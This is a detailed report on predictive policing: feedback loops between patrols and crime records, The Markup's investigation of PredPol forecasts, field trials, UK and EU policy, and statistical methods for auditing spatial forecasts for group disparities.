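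The researchers treated the city's crime records as complete and used the same 40% reporting rate for every neighbourhood and every type of crime. They also assumed that patrols did not deter crime and that officers were equally good at detecting it everywhere.

It is also hard to tell how much of the change over time came from feedback, because the simulation used real crimes, whose locations shifted with the seasons and other events. A comparison run in which the models learned about every crime, regardless of where police went, would have separated the effect of patrols from these shifts, but the study did not include one.

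### Evidence from deployed systems

Studies often cite the feedback loop between patrols and crime records as a known risk, but they usually rely on models for evidence. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists it among the dangers of hotspot mapping, with PredPol and the West Midlands knife-crime model as examples, and cites Ensign and colleagues' paper. *FairSense* (2025) simulates a loop in which incidents near hotspots are more likely to be discovered. Such simulations assume that patrols add records and show only what would follow.

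Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, tested that assumption in an unnamed American city of more than a million people, where police used PredPol to mark 500-foot squares for patrol. In November 2019 the police added home and commercial burglaries to the crimes used in the daytime forecast, which changed the squares officers saw. The software kept running the old forecast in the background, so Jabri could compare squares officers had received with similar squares they would have received without the change, controlling for each square's recent crimes.

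Marking a square reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, against an average of 9.3. It increased calls about gunshots by slightly more than 0.5 per 1,000, against an average of 0.49. Either officers heard more shots, or residents were more willing to report them with police nearby. Recorded traffic incidents also seemed to rise, but the evidence was weak.

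Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime in the forecast. PredPol's inputs in this city included serious crimes and gunshot calls. Serious crimes fell by much more than gunshot calls rose, so patrols probably reduced the number of records from a marked square. The next forecast for that square would then tend to fall, the opposite of a runaway loop, but this could move patrols away from a place where they were preventing crime. A forecast based on traffic offences could behave more like the urn.

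The study covers only the first half of the loop, from patrols to records. Jabri did not have location data for patrol cars and did not track whether the changed records altered later forecasts.

Field trials have found some of the same links. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports that police in Los Angeles made about twice as many arrests in squares chosen by an algorithm as in squares chosen by analysts. The algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report. Had it learned from arrests, the extra arrests would have raised its later forecasts for the same squares. The trial could not have detected a slow feedback loop, because police switched at random between the algorithm's map and the analysts' map from day to day, so patrols under one map could affect the records behind both.

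The link between patrols and records also depends on what officers do. In Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) forecast homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, partly because records of these crimes depend less on patrols. Under police policy, officers were to talk to residents and avoid strict enforcement of minor offences. More than 24,000 hotspot patrols led to four arrests, two of them for minor drug offences, so the patrols can have added very few arrest records.

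For most deployed systems, even the first step is uncertain. Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* could not establish whether officers had spent time in the areas that PredPol marked. The Dutch police started using their Crime Anticipation System in 2015 and began phasing it out in December 2025, after an evaluation. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* notes that the system relied on reports from citizens, which should have weakened any loop. But it also counted known suspects living near each square, and police work can increase that number. The register does not mention whether the evaluation looked for a loop.

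### Data that would settle the question

None of these studies follows the full loop from a forecast to patrols, new records and a changed forecast. To do that, researchers would need the forecasts that police received, the locations of patrol cars and a record of how police learned of each crime. They would also need a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as a victim survey. Jabri notes that a growing number of American police departments track their cars, but the department Jabri studied did not.

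Researchers could use past data to rerun the forecasts without the incidents that officers found on patrol. If the forecast map hardly changed, those incidents could not be contributing much to a feedback loop. If the forecasts for some districts dropped sharply, researchers could check whether those districts' share of officer-found incidents had grown after earlier forecasts sent more patrols there.

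An experiment would give stronger evidence. Fitzpatrick and colleagues divided each of Pittsburgh's six police zones in half and forecast hotspots in both halves, but gave police the forecasts for only one half, switching halves every week. This was a good way to test whether patrols reduce crime, and the hotspots shown to police had 25.3% fewer serious violent crimes than those not shown. But because both halves received similar treatment over the year, a slow feedback loop would not have made their records diverge.

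Keeping the same halves for several months would give any feedback loop time to develop. If records and forecasts rose in the patrolled halves while a victim survey showed no difference in crime, the extra patrols would be the likely cause of the rise. The police would have to withhold extra patrols from known hotspots for months, which is hard to justify if the patrols prevent violence. They could limit the harm by using forecasts of less serious offences, where officers have more discretion and the loop is more likely to appear.

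Outside researchers often cannot get the data for even the simpler test. FRA found that crime records with exact places, times and offence types are not readily available in EU countries, and that companies keep the details of most forecasting systems secret.

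## Police forecasting systems in use: what investigations and trials found

Police forces and their suppliers rarely let outsiders see crime forecasts, but PredPol left millions of its forecasts unprotected online. A link on the Los Angeles Police Department's website led to a cloud folder with daily reports for dozens of forces. Gizmodo found the folder and published an analysis with The Markup in 2021. This was the first independent study of forecasts PredPol had delivered, rather than forecasts researchers had produced with its published method.

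### PredPol's forecasts in 38 jurisdictions

Each report listed 500-foot squares for officers to patrol, with the date, the shift and the type of crime. The journalists kept only reports from American city and county forces that had at least six months of them, and dropped forecasts dated outside the period when a force used the software. This left 5.9 million forecasts for 38 jurisdictions between February 2018 and January 2021.

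They used each square's coordinates to find its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and added survey estimates of the residents' race and household income. They then ranked the block groups in each jurisdiction by number of forecasts and compared the top and bottom 5% with the whole jurisdiction. The table shows how many of the 38 jurisdictions had a higher share of each demographic group in these block groups than in the jurisdiction overall.

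| Group | Higher share in the most-targeted 5% | Higher share in the least-targeted 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

The clearest pattern is that white residents were over-represented where PredPol sent few patrols or none. The result for Latino residents is weaker, since it held in only 21 of 38 jurisdictions. On average, the Black share of the population was 28% higher in the most-targeted block groups than in the whole jurisdiction, and the white share was 17% lower. The gaps were much larger in some places, such as Salisbury, Maryland, where the median block group was about 26% Black and the most-targeted ones were at least 51% Black on average.

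In the smallest towns, the top 5% is a single block group, so the journalists also calculated a correlation for each jurisdiction across all its block groups. The median correlation between the number of forecasts and a group's share of the population was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents. The pattern was therefore widespread but usually not strong.

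Income showed a similar pattern. In 27 jurisdictions, households earning less than $45,000 a year made up a larger share of the most-targeted block groups than of the jurisdiction as a whole. In 33 jurisdictions, most of these households lived in block groups with more forecasts than the median.

Many forecasts fell on public housing. The journalists mapped 4,001 sites, including homeless shelters and subsidised homes for elderly people. In 22 jurisdictions, more than three-quarters of the sites were in block groups with more forecasts than the median. In ten jurisdictions, PredPol forecast crime nearly every day on blocks with public housing. At one complex in Jacksonville, Texas, it forecast an assault 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said Jacksonville had set up too many shifts, which produced repeat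 forecasts.

At Buena Vista, a low-income complex in Elgin, Illinois, The Markup counted 2,900 forecasts in 29 months, compared with 154 in a mostly white area about four miles away. The deputy police chief said that arrests and emergency calls at the complex were inputs to the algorithm. Officers spent a lot of time there because of police programmes focused on the complex, not because of the forecasts. Police decisions made without the software can therefore increase the number of forecasts it produces. Those decisions can also lead to evictions, because Elgin requires leases to allow eviction if a tenant or guest is involved in crime.

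### The check at the level of single blocks

A block group in the study contained 28 blocks on average, while a PredPol square is about the size of one block. A mostly white block group might therefore receive many forecasts because of one mostly Latino block, or the reverse. To check for this, The Markup used population figures for single blocks from the 2010 census, the latest available. It limited the check to 135 block groups that had forecasts and whose Black, Latino and white populations had changed by no more than 20% between 2010 and 2018.

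In 89 of the 135 block groups (66%), the block with the most forecasts had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the median block. If the Black and Latino shares are combined, a block picked at random would exceed the median about half the time. In 36 of the 46 mostly white block groups (78%), forecasts fell most often on blocks with a higher Black or Latino share. In one mostly white block group in the Northridge area of Los Angeles, every forecast was for a block whose residents were almost all Latino.

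Using larger areas therefore probably made the racial gap look smaller than it was. But the 135 block groups were only 2% of those in the study, and neighbourhoods with stable populations may differ from the rest.

### Forecasts and arrests

The journalists filed more than 100 requests for police records, and 11 departments supplied arrest data. In the areas PredPol marked, arrest rates were the same on days with and without a forecast. A separate comparison of weekly averages in 10 departments showed no strong correlation between forecasts and arrests.

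In all 11 departments, the most-targeted block groups had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. The software mostly recommended places where police already made many arrests, but a forecast on a given day didn't noticeably change how many they made.

This could mean that forecasts had little effect on policing, or that officers ignored them. Nearly every department refused to release records of when officers visited the marked squares. A sergeant in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said the force had never shared the forecasts with individual officers. Some of the arrest data also left out young people and other groups.

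### What the investigation measured

The Markup compared where PredPol recommended patrols with census data on who lived there, but did not check whether the forecast crimes happened. If a block group with ten times as many forecasts as another also had ten times as much crime, the comparison would not show it. The study is therefore strong evidence of unequal exposure to recommended patrols, but it does not show that the forecasts were less accurate for Black, Latino or poor residents.

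The people in a square also may not live there. In ten of the 38 jurisdictions, the usual racial and income patterns did not appear. Many of the forecasts in Farmers Branch, Texas, were for shopping-centre car parks and sports fields in richer, whiter areas. In Piscataway, New Jersey, many concerned drink-driving or traffic offences on main roads. The analysis assigned these forecasts to people living nearby, although officers would mostly have met drivers and shoppers.

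PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete", but did not explain what was missing. He said it included reports generated after some contracts had ended and the duplicate shifts in Jacksonville. The journalists had already removed the post-contract reports, and they kept the Jacksonville duplicates because police had received those forecasts.

MacDonald also argued that the software had no demographic information and that heavily targeted areas had more patrol squares because their residents reported more crime. This may be partly true. The Markup cited federal survey results showing that white victims of violence were less likely to go to the police than Black or Latino victims. People earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than those earning $25,000 or less. But these figures, like the Bogotá simulation, also undermine the claim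 that victim reports make a forecast neutral.

Not all the forecasts rested on victims' reports, despite the claim that they did. In response to the Oakland study, PredPol had said that it did not use drug offences, and it advised its customers against forecasting them. Four police forces forecast them anyway, and Piscataway received nearly 9,600 drug forecasts. MacDonald said that police forces decide for themselves how to use the software.

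### The accuracy test in Plainfield

PredPol's forecasts are hard to test because a patrol may prevent the crime that the software predicted. Plainfield, New Jersey, came close to a natural experiment because its police bought the forecasts but hardly used them. The Markup obtained the city's crime reports and its log of police visits to the squares where PredPol had predicted crime. PredPol made 23,760 forecasts between 25 February and 18 December 2018, and officers visited only 129 of those squares during the shift the forecast covered. Police officials said that even those visits were coincidences and that they had never used the software to direct patrols.

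The journalists discarded the 129 forecasts and checked the other 23,631 against reported crimes. They counted a forecast as correct if police recorded the predicted type of crime in the square during the shift, which lasted just over 11 hours. The journalists enlarged the squares to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses.

| Type of crime | Forecasts | Recorded crimes | Crimes forecast correctly | Share of forecasts correct |
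|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |

Fewer than 100 forecasts across all types were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. The software correctly forecast 34 of the 336 recorded crimes of the types it was meant to predict, or 10%.

The success rate looks worse than it is because there were far more forecasts than crimes. If each of the 336 crimes had matched exactly one forecast, the rate would still have been only 1.4%. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 470 squares of the size used in the test. A square chosen at random for one shift would have had a recorded robbery or aggravated assault about 0.05% of the time. PredPol's forecasts for these crimes were around 12 times better than chance, and its burglary forecasts were two or three times better. The Markup concluded that the software did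 slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems too harsh for robbery and assault.

Beating a random guess is a low standard, however, because crime clusters in places that local officers know. Elgin's police chief wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. A stronger test would compare the forecasts with a simple map of last year's crimes.

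In a 2019 federal survey, 41% of victims of violent crime said the incident had been reported to police. If that rate applied evenly across Plainfield, counting unreported crimes would raise the success rate for robbery and assault from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

The test did not compare neighbourhoods, so it does not directly measure a gap between groups. But when more than 99% of forecasts are false positives, the false positives fall in almost the same places as the forecasts. If the forecasts are concentrated in Black or poor neighbourhoods, the false positives are too, even if the success rate is equal everywhere. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed an early academic paper by PredPol's founders, said in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* that sending police where no crime occurs can do harm as well as waste time.

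### The Los Angeles trial

PredPol's developers tested an early version of the method with the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, studied whether the method reduced crime. Brantingham and colleagues later used the same trial to look for racial bias in arrests. Two of the later study's three researchers, Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler, had co-founded PredPol.

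Every day, the software and a police analyst each selected 20 squares in each of three police divisions. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing who or what had made it. The researchers then compared arrests on days with the software's map to arrests on days with the analyst's.

The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions or inside the marked squares. The table breaks down the doubling of arrests inside the squares. The software's figures for North Hollywood are scaled up because it had fewer software days.

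| Division | Analyst's squares: Black, Latino, white | Software's squares: Black, Latino, white | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes: analyst, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 2, 23, 8 | 9, 37, 15 | 14.9, 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 9, 19, 6 | 15, 31, 11 | 7.0, 5.6 |
| Southwest | 71, 25, 6 | 158, 44, 6 | 10.3, 10.7 |

The software's squares had two to three times as many recorded crimes as the analysts' squares. Relative to those crimes, arrests were no higher with the software, and in Foothill they were lower. Brantingham and colleagues think the higher crime counts probably explain the extra arrests. That is reasonable, but it relies on recorded crime, and officers who patrol a square may also record more crime there.

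The racial comparison cannot rule out a moderate difference. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests inside the squares was 70% with the analysts' map (102 arrests) and 76% with the software's (208 arrests). With so few arrests, a gap of that size could easily be chance, but it could also be real. The comparison for whole divisions is even less informative. Only about 6% of arrests on software days took place inside the squares, so even a large change there would hardly alter the overall figures.

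The racial mix of arrests can also stay the same while many more people from one group are arrested in a particular place. Inside Southwest's squares, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of white people stayed at six. Across the whole division, however, arrests of Black people fell slightly, from 1,887 to 1,818.

Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that arrests may not reflect stops and searches, and that the trial cannot show whether the usual pattern of arrests was biased. They also limit their result to forecasts based on reported property crime, and say there may be reason for pessimism if police base forecasts on arrests or discretionary offences instead.

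The trial found that, at the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the software's map and 3.5% with the analysts' map. Only the software's reduction was statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research on crime programmes, describes the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with analysts' forecasts. This overstates the result, because Brantingham and colleagues say the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the software's map reduced crime more than the analysts' map did.

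### Patrol exposure in Indianapolis

The developers also examined how much patrol their method would give each racial group. Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (2018), trained a self-exciting model on Indianapolis crimes from 2012 and used it to choose 50 squares, each 300 metres wide, for every day of 2013. They ran it separately for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft. No officers followed the maps. The researchers assumed that every chosen square would get the same amount of patrol and calculated:

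patrol exposure of a group = average number of its members living in the day's hotspots ÷ its members in the whole city

Suppose a city has 100,000 white and 50,000 Black residents, and on an average day 1,000 of each live in hotspots. The exposures are 1% and 2%, so Black residents have twice the exposure of white residents. In Indianapolis, Black residents had 1.5 to 2.5 times the exposure of white residents, and Hispanic residents had two to four times. The Markup reported the upper figure as "up to 400 percent more", but four times as much is 300% more.

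For a fairer variant, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective, much as Zheng and colleagues later did for ride-hailing:

objective = fit to recorded crimes − χ × Σ (exposure of one group − exposure of another)²

The sum covers each pair of groups, and χ sets the penalty's weight. At the chosen value of χ, exposure became nearly equal for robbery and car theft. For burglary and aggravated assault, Black and Hispanic residents still had 20% to 35% more exposure than white residents. Hotspots moved towards the city centre and towards mostly white areas in the north and south.

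The researchers measured accuracy as the share of crimes inside the hotspots divided by the hotspots' share of the city's area. Hotspots that cover 1% of the city and contain 10% of its crimes would score 10, and random squares would score 1. The original model scored 30% to 250% higher than the fairer one, depending on the type of crime. The fairer model still scored between 6 and just over 15.

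Both versions used the numbers of white, Black and Hispanic residents in each area as inputs, but PredPol's product did not. The exposure figures therefore come from software that closely resembles the commercial product but is not identical to it.

The company did not adopt the fairer variant or send the study to its police customers. MacDonald told The Markup that the change would reduce protection for vulnerable neighbourhoods with the most victims, a problem Mohler and colleagues had also raised. If biased arrests inflate the crime records in minority areas, the original model's extra accuracy is overstated and the penalty corrects for this. But if residents of those areas really are victims more often, the penalty takes patrols away from them. They did not test which was true in Indianapolis.

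### Why these findings do not contradict each other

The Los Angeles trial compared the software with human analysts, while the other studies of race compared its forecasts with the racial makeup of the population. Suppose a quarter of a city's residents are Black, and both the software and an analyst put 15 of 20 patrol squares in all-Black neighbourhoods and the other five in areas with no Black residents. A trial would find no difference, yet Black residents would have nine times the exposure to patrols of other residents. The Los Angeles trial therefore tested whether replacing analysts with software changes the racial mix of arrests, but not whether both send too many officers to the same streets.

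The findings on arrests also come from different comparisons. In Los Angeles, arrests inside marked squares doubled because the software chose squares with more recorded crime than those the analysts chose. In the 11 departments, The Markup compared the same areas on days with and without a forecast. The Los Angeles police also urged officers to spend spare time in the squares and logged how long they stayed, while Plainfield's police did neither consistently.

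Low accuracy in Plainfield does not contradict good scores in Indianapolis, because the measures differ. A model can place its hotspots in areas with ten times the average crime even if almost all its predictions of a specific type of crime in one square during one shift are wrong. The cities, years and versions of the model also differed.

How much of the unequal exposure reflects unequal victimisation remains in dispute. None of these studies could settle the question, because none had a measure of crime independent of police records.

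### PredPol's closure and its successors

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The police department cited budget cuts, but its inspector general had already been unable to determine whether the software worked, and campaigners had protested against it. By late 2021, only 15 of the 38 forces in the investigation were still customers, and two of those said they no longer used it.

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol system. According to The Markup, SoundThinking said it had not bought PredPol's crime-prediction code. It had already acquired another forecasting product, HunchLab, in 2018.

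Forecasting has continued under other names. SoundThinking sells ResourceRouter, which recommends patrol locations based on forecasts of gunfire, homicide, aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and theft, including car theft. The company says it leaves out minor and nuisance offences because they are more open to biased enforcement. This should weaken any feedback loop, but not the effect of unequal reporting by victims.

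SoundThinking has also announced that the number of agencies using ResourceRouter more than doubled. An officer in East Chicago, Indiana, credited it with helping to fill the gap after the force lost 45% of its staff. Police in Worcester, Massachusetts, also use it, according to the Atlas of Surveillance's *Worcester Police Department*. One study examined the forecasts PredPol delivered, but nobody appears to have published a similar study of ResourceRouter's.

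### Police forecasting in the United Kingdom

Amnesty International UK's 2025 report *Automated Racism* found that at least 33 British police forces have used systems to forecast crime or assess risk, and that 32 of them had used systems that focus on places. Amnesty says the systems use discriminatory data and "supercharge racism". The count does not show how many forces still rely on forecasting or how far it changes their patrols.

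In August 2025 the UK government announced an interactive crime map for England and Wales, to be fully operational by 2030, with £4 million for the first stage and prototypes due by April 2026. According to its announcement, *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, the map will combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records, the locations of past incidents and the behaviour of known offenders.

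Officials argue that police and other services could send their resources to the right places before someone is hurt, which would help to halve knife crime and violence against women and girls within a decade. UKRI, the public body that runs the project, adds in *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* that Britain has never had a single view of where crime occurs. Knife crime charities largely welcomed the plan, but one, St Giles, also warned that some communities risked unfair profiling and that technology had to be accompanied by early help and action on poverty.

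Data from councils and social services could make the map more accurate because they may reveal risks that victims never report to police. But these records mainly cover people who use public services, so they could also act as a proxy for low income.

The project entered its second phase in April 2026, as part of a £50 million research programme. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme to Make Britain's Streets Safer* (2026) describes a map that will show concentrations of crime street by street. Local trials will combine the map with community projects and other measures. The goal is to cut targeted crime by 30%, starting with knife crime. The programme will also develop new ways to measure public trust in the police. Neither announcement describes a method for checking whether the map's errors fall unequally on different neighbourhoods.

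A new national centre, PoliceAI, could take on that job. The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* announced its launch in June 2026 with £75 million over three years. The centre will arrange independent tests of AI models for accuracy and bias and publish a register of police AI tools. The government has promised a first version of the register for the autumn, and expects the centre's work to free up time equal to 3,000 extra officers. The centre's priorities for its first year are digital evidence, deepfakes, retail crime and stolen tools, and do not include crime forecasting.

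The tests will build on those for live facial recognition, where testers can count mistakes directly because they know whose face is in each picture. To test a crime map, they would need victim surveys or hospital data as well as police records.

For now, each force decides which tools to adopt. *Fragmented Futures?*, an early paper from a university project that maps police AI, found uneven uptake and varying standards of oversight, despite extensive national guidance. The UK government says police use of AI should be lawful, ethical and transparent, with a robust assessment of each algorithm before use. By mid-2026 the project had found more than 70 AI tools in England and Wales, according to Cardoso's article *Police use of AI* (2026) for the civil liberties group Liberty.

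Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, argued in June 2026 that forces should not have to wait for a new law each time they want to use new technology. Cardoso agrees that waiting would be impractical. Liberty proposes a single legal framework for all such tools, and argues in *Predictive policing* that PoliceAI will need one to be effective. Such a framework would meet Rowley's objection if it set general requirements, such as published tests, instead of approving products one by one.

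### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some predictions about who will commit a crime, but the ban does not cover forecasts of where crime will occur. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

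The ban does not apply to a system that marks a street because of recent burglaries, since the system makes no prediction about a particular person. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions also exclude place-based forecasts in principle. The ban can apply if police use the location to score individuals, for example by rating someone as a likely burglar because they live on a marked street.

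Some systems fall between these cases. The Dutch police's forecasts counted known suspects living near each square, but they still rated the square. The wording of Article 5 probably leaves such a system outside the ban, even though information about individuals helps decide where officers go.

The Act also sets requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Its list of high-risk police uses includes tools that assess a person's risk of offending or profile people during investigations, but not forecasts for places. A force that bases its forecasts only on the times and locations of past crimes could therefore avoid those requirements as well, although data protection and anti-discrimination law would still apply.

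## Carrying out an audit of a city forecast

An audit of a city forecast compares predictions with outcomes district by district to find out whether the errors harm some groups more than others. The calculations are fairly short. Most of the effort goes into getting the right data and telling a real gap from a chance one. A sensible order of work is:

1. Name the decision that depends on the forecast and the direction of error that does harm.
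2. Obtain the forecasts as staff received them, with dates and times, and the outcomes.
3. Link each district to census data.
4. Choose the groups and error measures before seeing any results.
5. Estimate the gaps, with a range of uncertainty for each.
6. Repeat the estimates with other district boundaries.
7. Trace any gap to the records, the model or the decision rule.

### Decision, data and plan

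If a city uses a forecast to schedule street-light repair crews, under-prediction leaves lights broken, while over-prediction mostly wastes the crews' time. With police patrols, errors in either direction can do harm, so the auditor needs separate results for over-prediction and under-prediction.

An audit has to use the forecasts staff had at the time. If the developer reruns today's model on last year's dates, the model may already have been trained on the outcomes it is supposed to predict, which would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Outcome records also change as late reports arrive and police reclassify offences, so the auditor should note when the city extracted the data.

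Police beats and repair zones often cut across census tracts. Suppose a beat covers half the area of a tract with 4,000 residents. Splitting the population by area gives the beat 2,000 people, but if the other half of the tract is a park, all 4,000 live in the beat. Using population counts for individual blocks prevents most of these mistakes.

The audit plan needs to be dated and published before the data arrive, to guard against anyone picking comparisons for their results. An auditor who tries five error measures on four demographic groups makes 20 comparisons. Even if the forecast is fair, the chance that at least one of 20 independent comparisons looks significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A developer can also search the same 20 comparisons for one that shows no gap.

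### Few events in small districts

Suppose 100 districts each average two new broken lights a week, the lights break independently, and the forecast is two for every district. No forecast could do better. In a typical week, about 14 districts will still have no new broken lights and about five will have five or more, so a list of the worst-predicted districts would reflect only chance.

Over a year, each district would have 104 faults on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the typical chance error falls from 70% of the average to 10%. But a longer period may span several versions of the model, so the auditor should also ask when the developer changed it.

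### Errors shared by neighbours

Combining many districts also reduces chance error, but much less if neighbouring districts tend to have the same error. A closed railway line, for example, can raise demand for cars in every district around it. If districts belong to neighbourhoods of equal size and only errors within the same neighbourhood are related, then:

variance of a group's average error = (*s*² ÷ *n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

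Here *s* is the standard deviation of the districts' errors, *n* is the number of districts in the group, *m* is the number in each neighbourhood, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same neighbourhood.

Suppose a city has 200 majority-Black districts and 200 others, grouped into neighbourhoods of 20 districts each. The errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the gap between the two groups is 3 points. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from 1 to 5 points, and the auditor would report a clear disparity. If ρ is 0.3, the term in square brackets is 6.7 and the interval becomes 2.6 times as wide, running from about −2 to 8 points. The 400 districts then carry as much information as 60 independent ones.

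Segregation makes this worse. The calculation assumes that each neighbourhood belongs entirely to one group. If every neighbourhood instead contained ten districts from each group, an error shared across a neighbourhood would affect both groups equally and cancel out of the gap between them.

Lehner (2026) explains in *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* that the usual formula for uncertainty leaves out the products of different districts' errors. *Recent developments in spatial econometrics* (2026) notes that ignoring correlation between districts can make findings spurious. One remedy adds the products back for every pair of districts within a chosen distance, usually giving closer pairs more weight. Lehner found that both very short and very long distances understate the uncertainty, although many researchers assume that a longer distance is the cautious choice. He recommends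 using the distance at which the average product of two districts' errors first falls to zero.

The other common remedy is spatial block resampling. An ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing single districts at random, again and again, which separates neighbours and treats each one as fresh evidence. Block resampling draws them together. *Using spatial modeling to address covariate measurement error* (2025) gives a procedure that an auditor can apply to districts:

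1. Pick a district at random and centre a rectangle of fixed size on it.
2. Add every district in the rectangle to a new sample.
3. Repeat until the new sample has as many districts as the city.
4. Calculate the gap in the new sample.

The standard deviation of the gaps from 1,000 rounds of resampling serves as the standard error. Each draw of a district should include all its errors for the period, because errors on successive days are often related too.

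Block resampling can produce unreliable intervals. *A valid and fast spatial bootstrap for correlation functions* (2008) notes that joining blocks places districts side by side that are not really neighbours, and cites simulations in which the intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. Ogunsola and Johnson (2026), in *A unified framework for estimating direct causal effect under spatial confounding*, tested 95% intervals on simulated data from 150 locations. Intervals from block resampling contained the target value 98% of the time in one setting but only 68% in another, where ordinary intervals contained it 75% of the time. They attribute the low coverage to uncertainty from an earlier estimation step, which none of the intervals included. An audit that first corrects the records with estimated reporting rates could have the same problem.

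Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra (2022), in *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation*, suggest testing for spatial autocorrelation and filtering it out before measuring bias. In a segregated city, race also varies by neighbourhood, so the filter could remove part of the gap that residents experience. An auditor who uses it should report the gap before and after filtering.

An interval that includes zero does not prove that a forecast is fair, whichever method the auditor chooses. An interval from −2 to 8 points, for example, is also consistent with a gap of 8 points.

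### Results that change with the boundaries

Suppose four squares in a row each have 100 residents and 100 trips. The two outer squares are 10% Black, and the model predicts their trips exactly. The two inner squares are 90% Black, and the model predicts 20 too few trips in each. If the auditor joins the first square to the second and the third to the fourth, both districts are 50% Black and the model under-predicts trips by 10% in each, so there is no gap between them. If the auditor instead joins the two inner squares and leaves the outer ones separate, the model under-predicts trips by 20% in the middle district, which is 90% Black, and makes no error in the other two.

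An audit's results depend on the size and position of the areas it uses, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Someone can also draw boundaries that hide a disparity, as in gerrymandering. *Spatial Fairness* (2024) observes that no division of a map is likely to be generally accepted, whereas tax law at least provides agreed thresholds for income.

Shaham and colleagues proved that splitting districts further can never lower the average calibration error across them, weighted by population. If a model predicts 20 percentage points too high in one half of a district and 20 too low in the other, the district's error is zero, but after a split each half has an error of 20 points. A city could therefore improve its score by drawing larger districts, and a score for 50 districts is not comparable with one for 500.

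The auditor should start with the districts that staff use to make the decision, then repeat the estimates with smaller units, larger units and a shifted grid, and publish the full range of results. The Markup, for example, used smaller units when it checked PredPol forecasts on single blocks.

### From districts to people

Even with sound boundaries, an auditor cannot tell from a gap between districts which residents the forecast missed, but can calculate a range for each group. Suppose 100 people in a district want a ride, 80 of them are Black, and the forecast misses 30 of the 100. At most 20 of the 30 can be non-Black, so between 10 and 30 are Black. The forecast therefore missed between 12.5% and 37.5% of the Black riders, and between none and all of the others.

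If 98 of the 100 riders were Black, the forecast must have missed between 29% and 31% of Black riders. District data are therefore more informative about people in highly segregated areas, provided the auditor knows the racial makeup of the riders and not just of the residents.

### The spatial scan test

A scan test searches many areas for one whose outcomes differ from those elsewhere on the map. *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adapted the test from a method for finding clusters of disease. This version uses yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a forecast predicted a fault that later occurred.

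The auditor first lists candidate regions, which can be grid cells or overlapping squares of different sizes. In one search, Sacharidis and colleagues placed squares of 20 sizes around each of 100 centres, making 2,000 regions.

For each region, the auditor compares two explanations of the data: that the success rate is the same everywhere, or that it has one value inside the region and another outside. The likelihood ratio measures how much better the second explanation fits. Its logarithm is the sum of the following expression for the inside and the outside:

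hits × ln(local rate ÷ overall rate) + misses × ln[(1 − local rate) ÷ (1 − overall rate)]

Suppose a forecast predicted 600 of a city's 1,000 faults, including 40 of the 100 in one region and 560 of the 900 elsewhere. The region contributes 8.1 to the log-likelihood ratio and the rest of the city contributes 0.9, for a total of 9.0. For a tiny region where the forecast predicted none of five faults, the ratio is only 4.6, because five faults are weak evidence even though a rate of 0% is more extreme than 40%.

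To judge the highest ratio on the map, the auditor simulates a fair forecast. The faults stay where they were, but the computer marks each one as a hit with a probability of 60%, searches all the regions again and notes the highest ratio. If only two of 999 simulated maps beat the real one, the real map ranks third out of 1,000 and the p-value is 0.003. Because every simulated map contributes its most extreme region, the test allows for the number of regions searched. A small p-value is evidence against fairness. (One sentence in the paper states this rule the wrong way round.)

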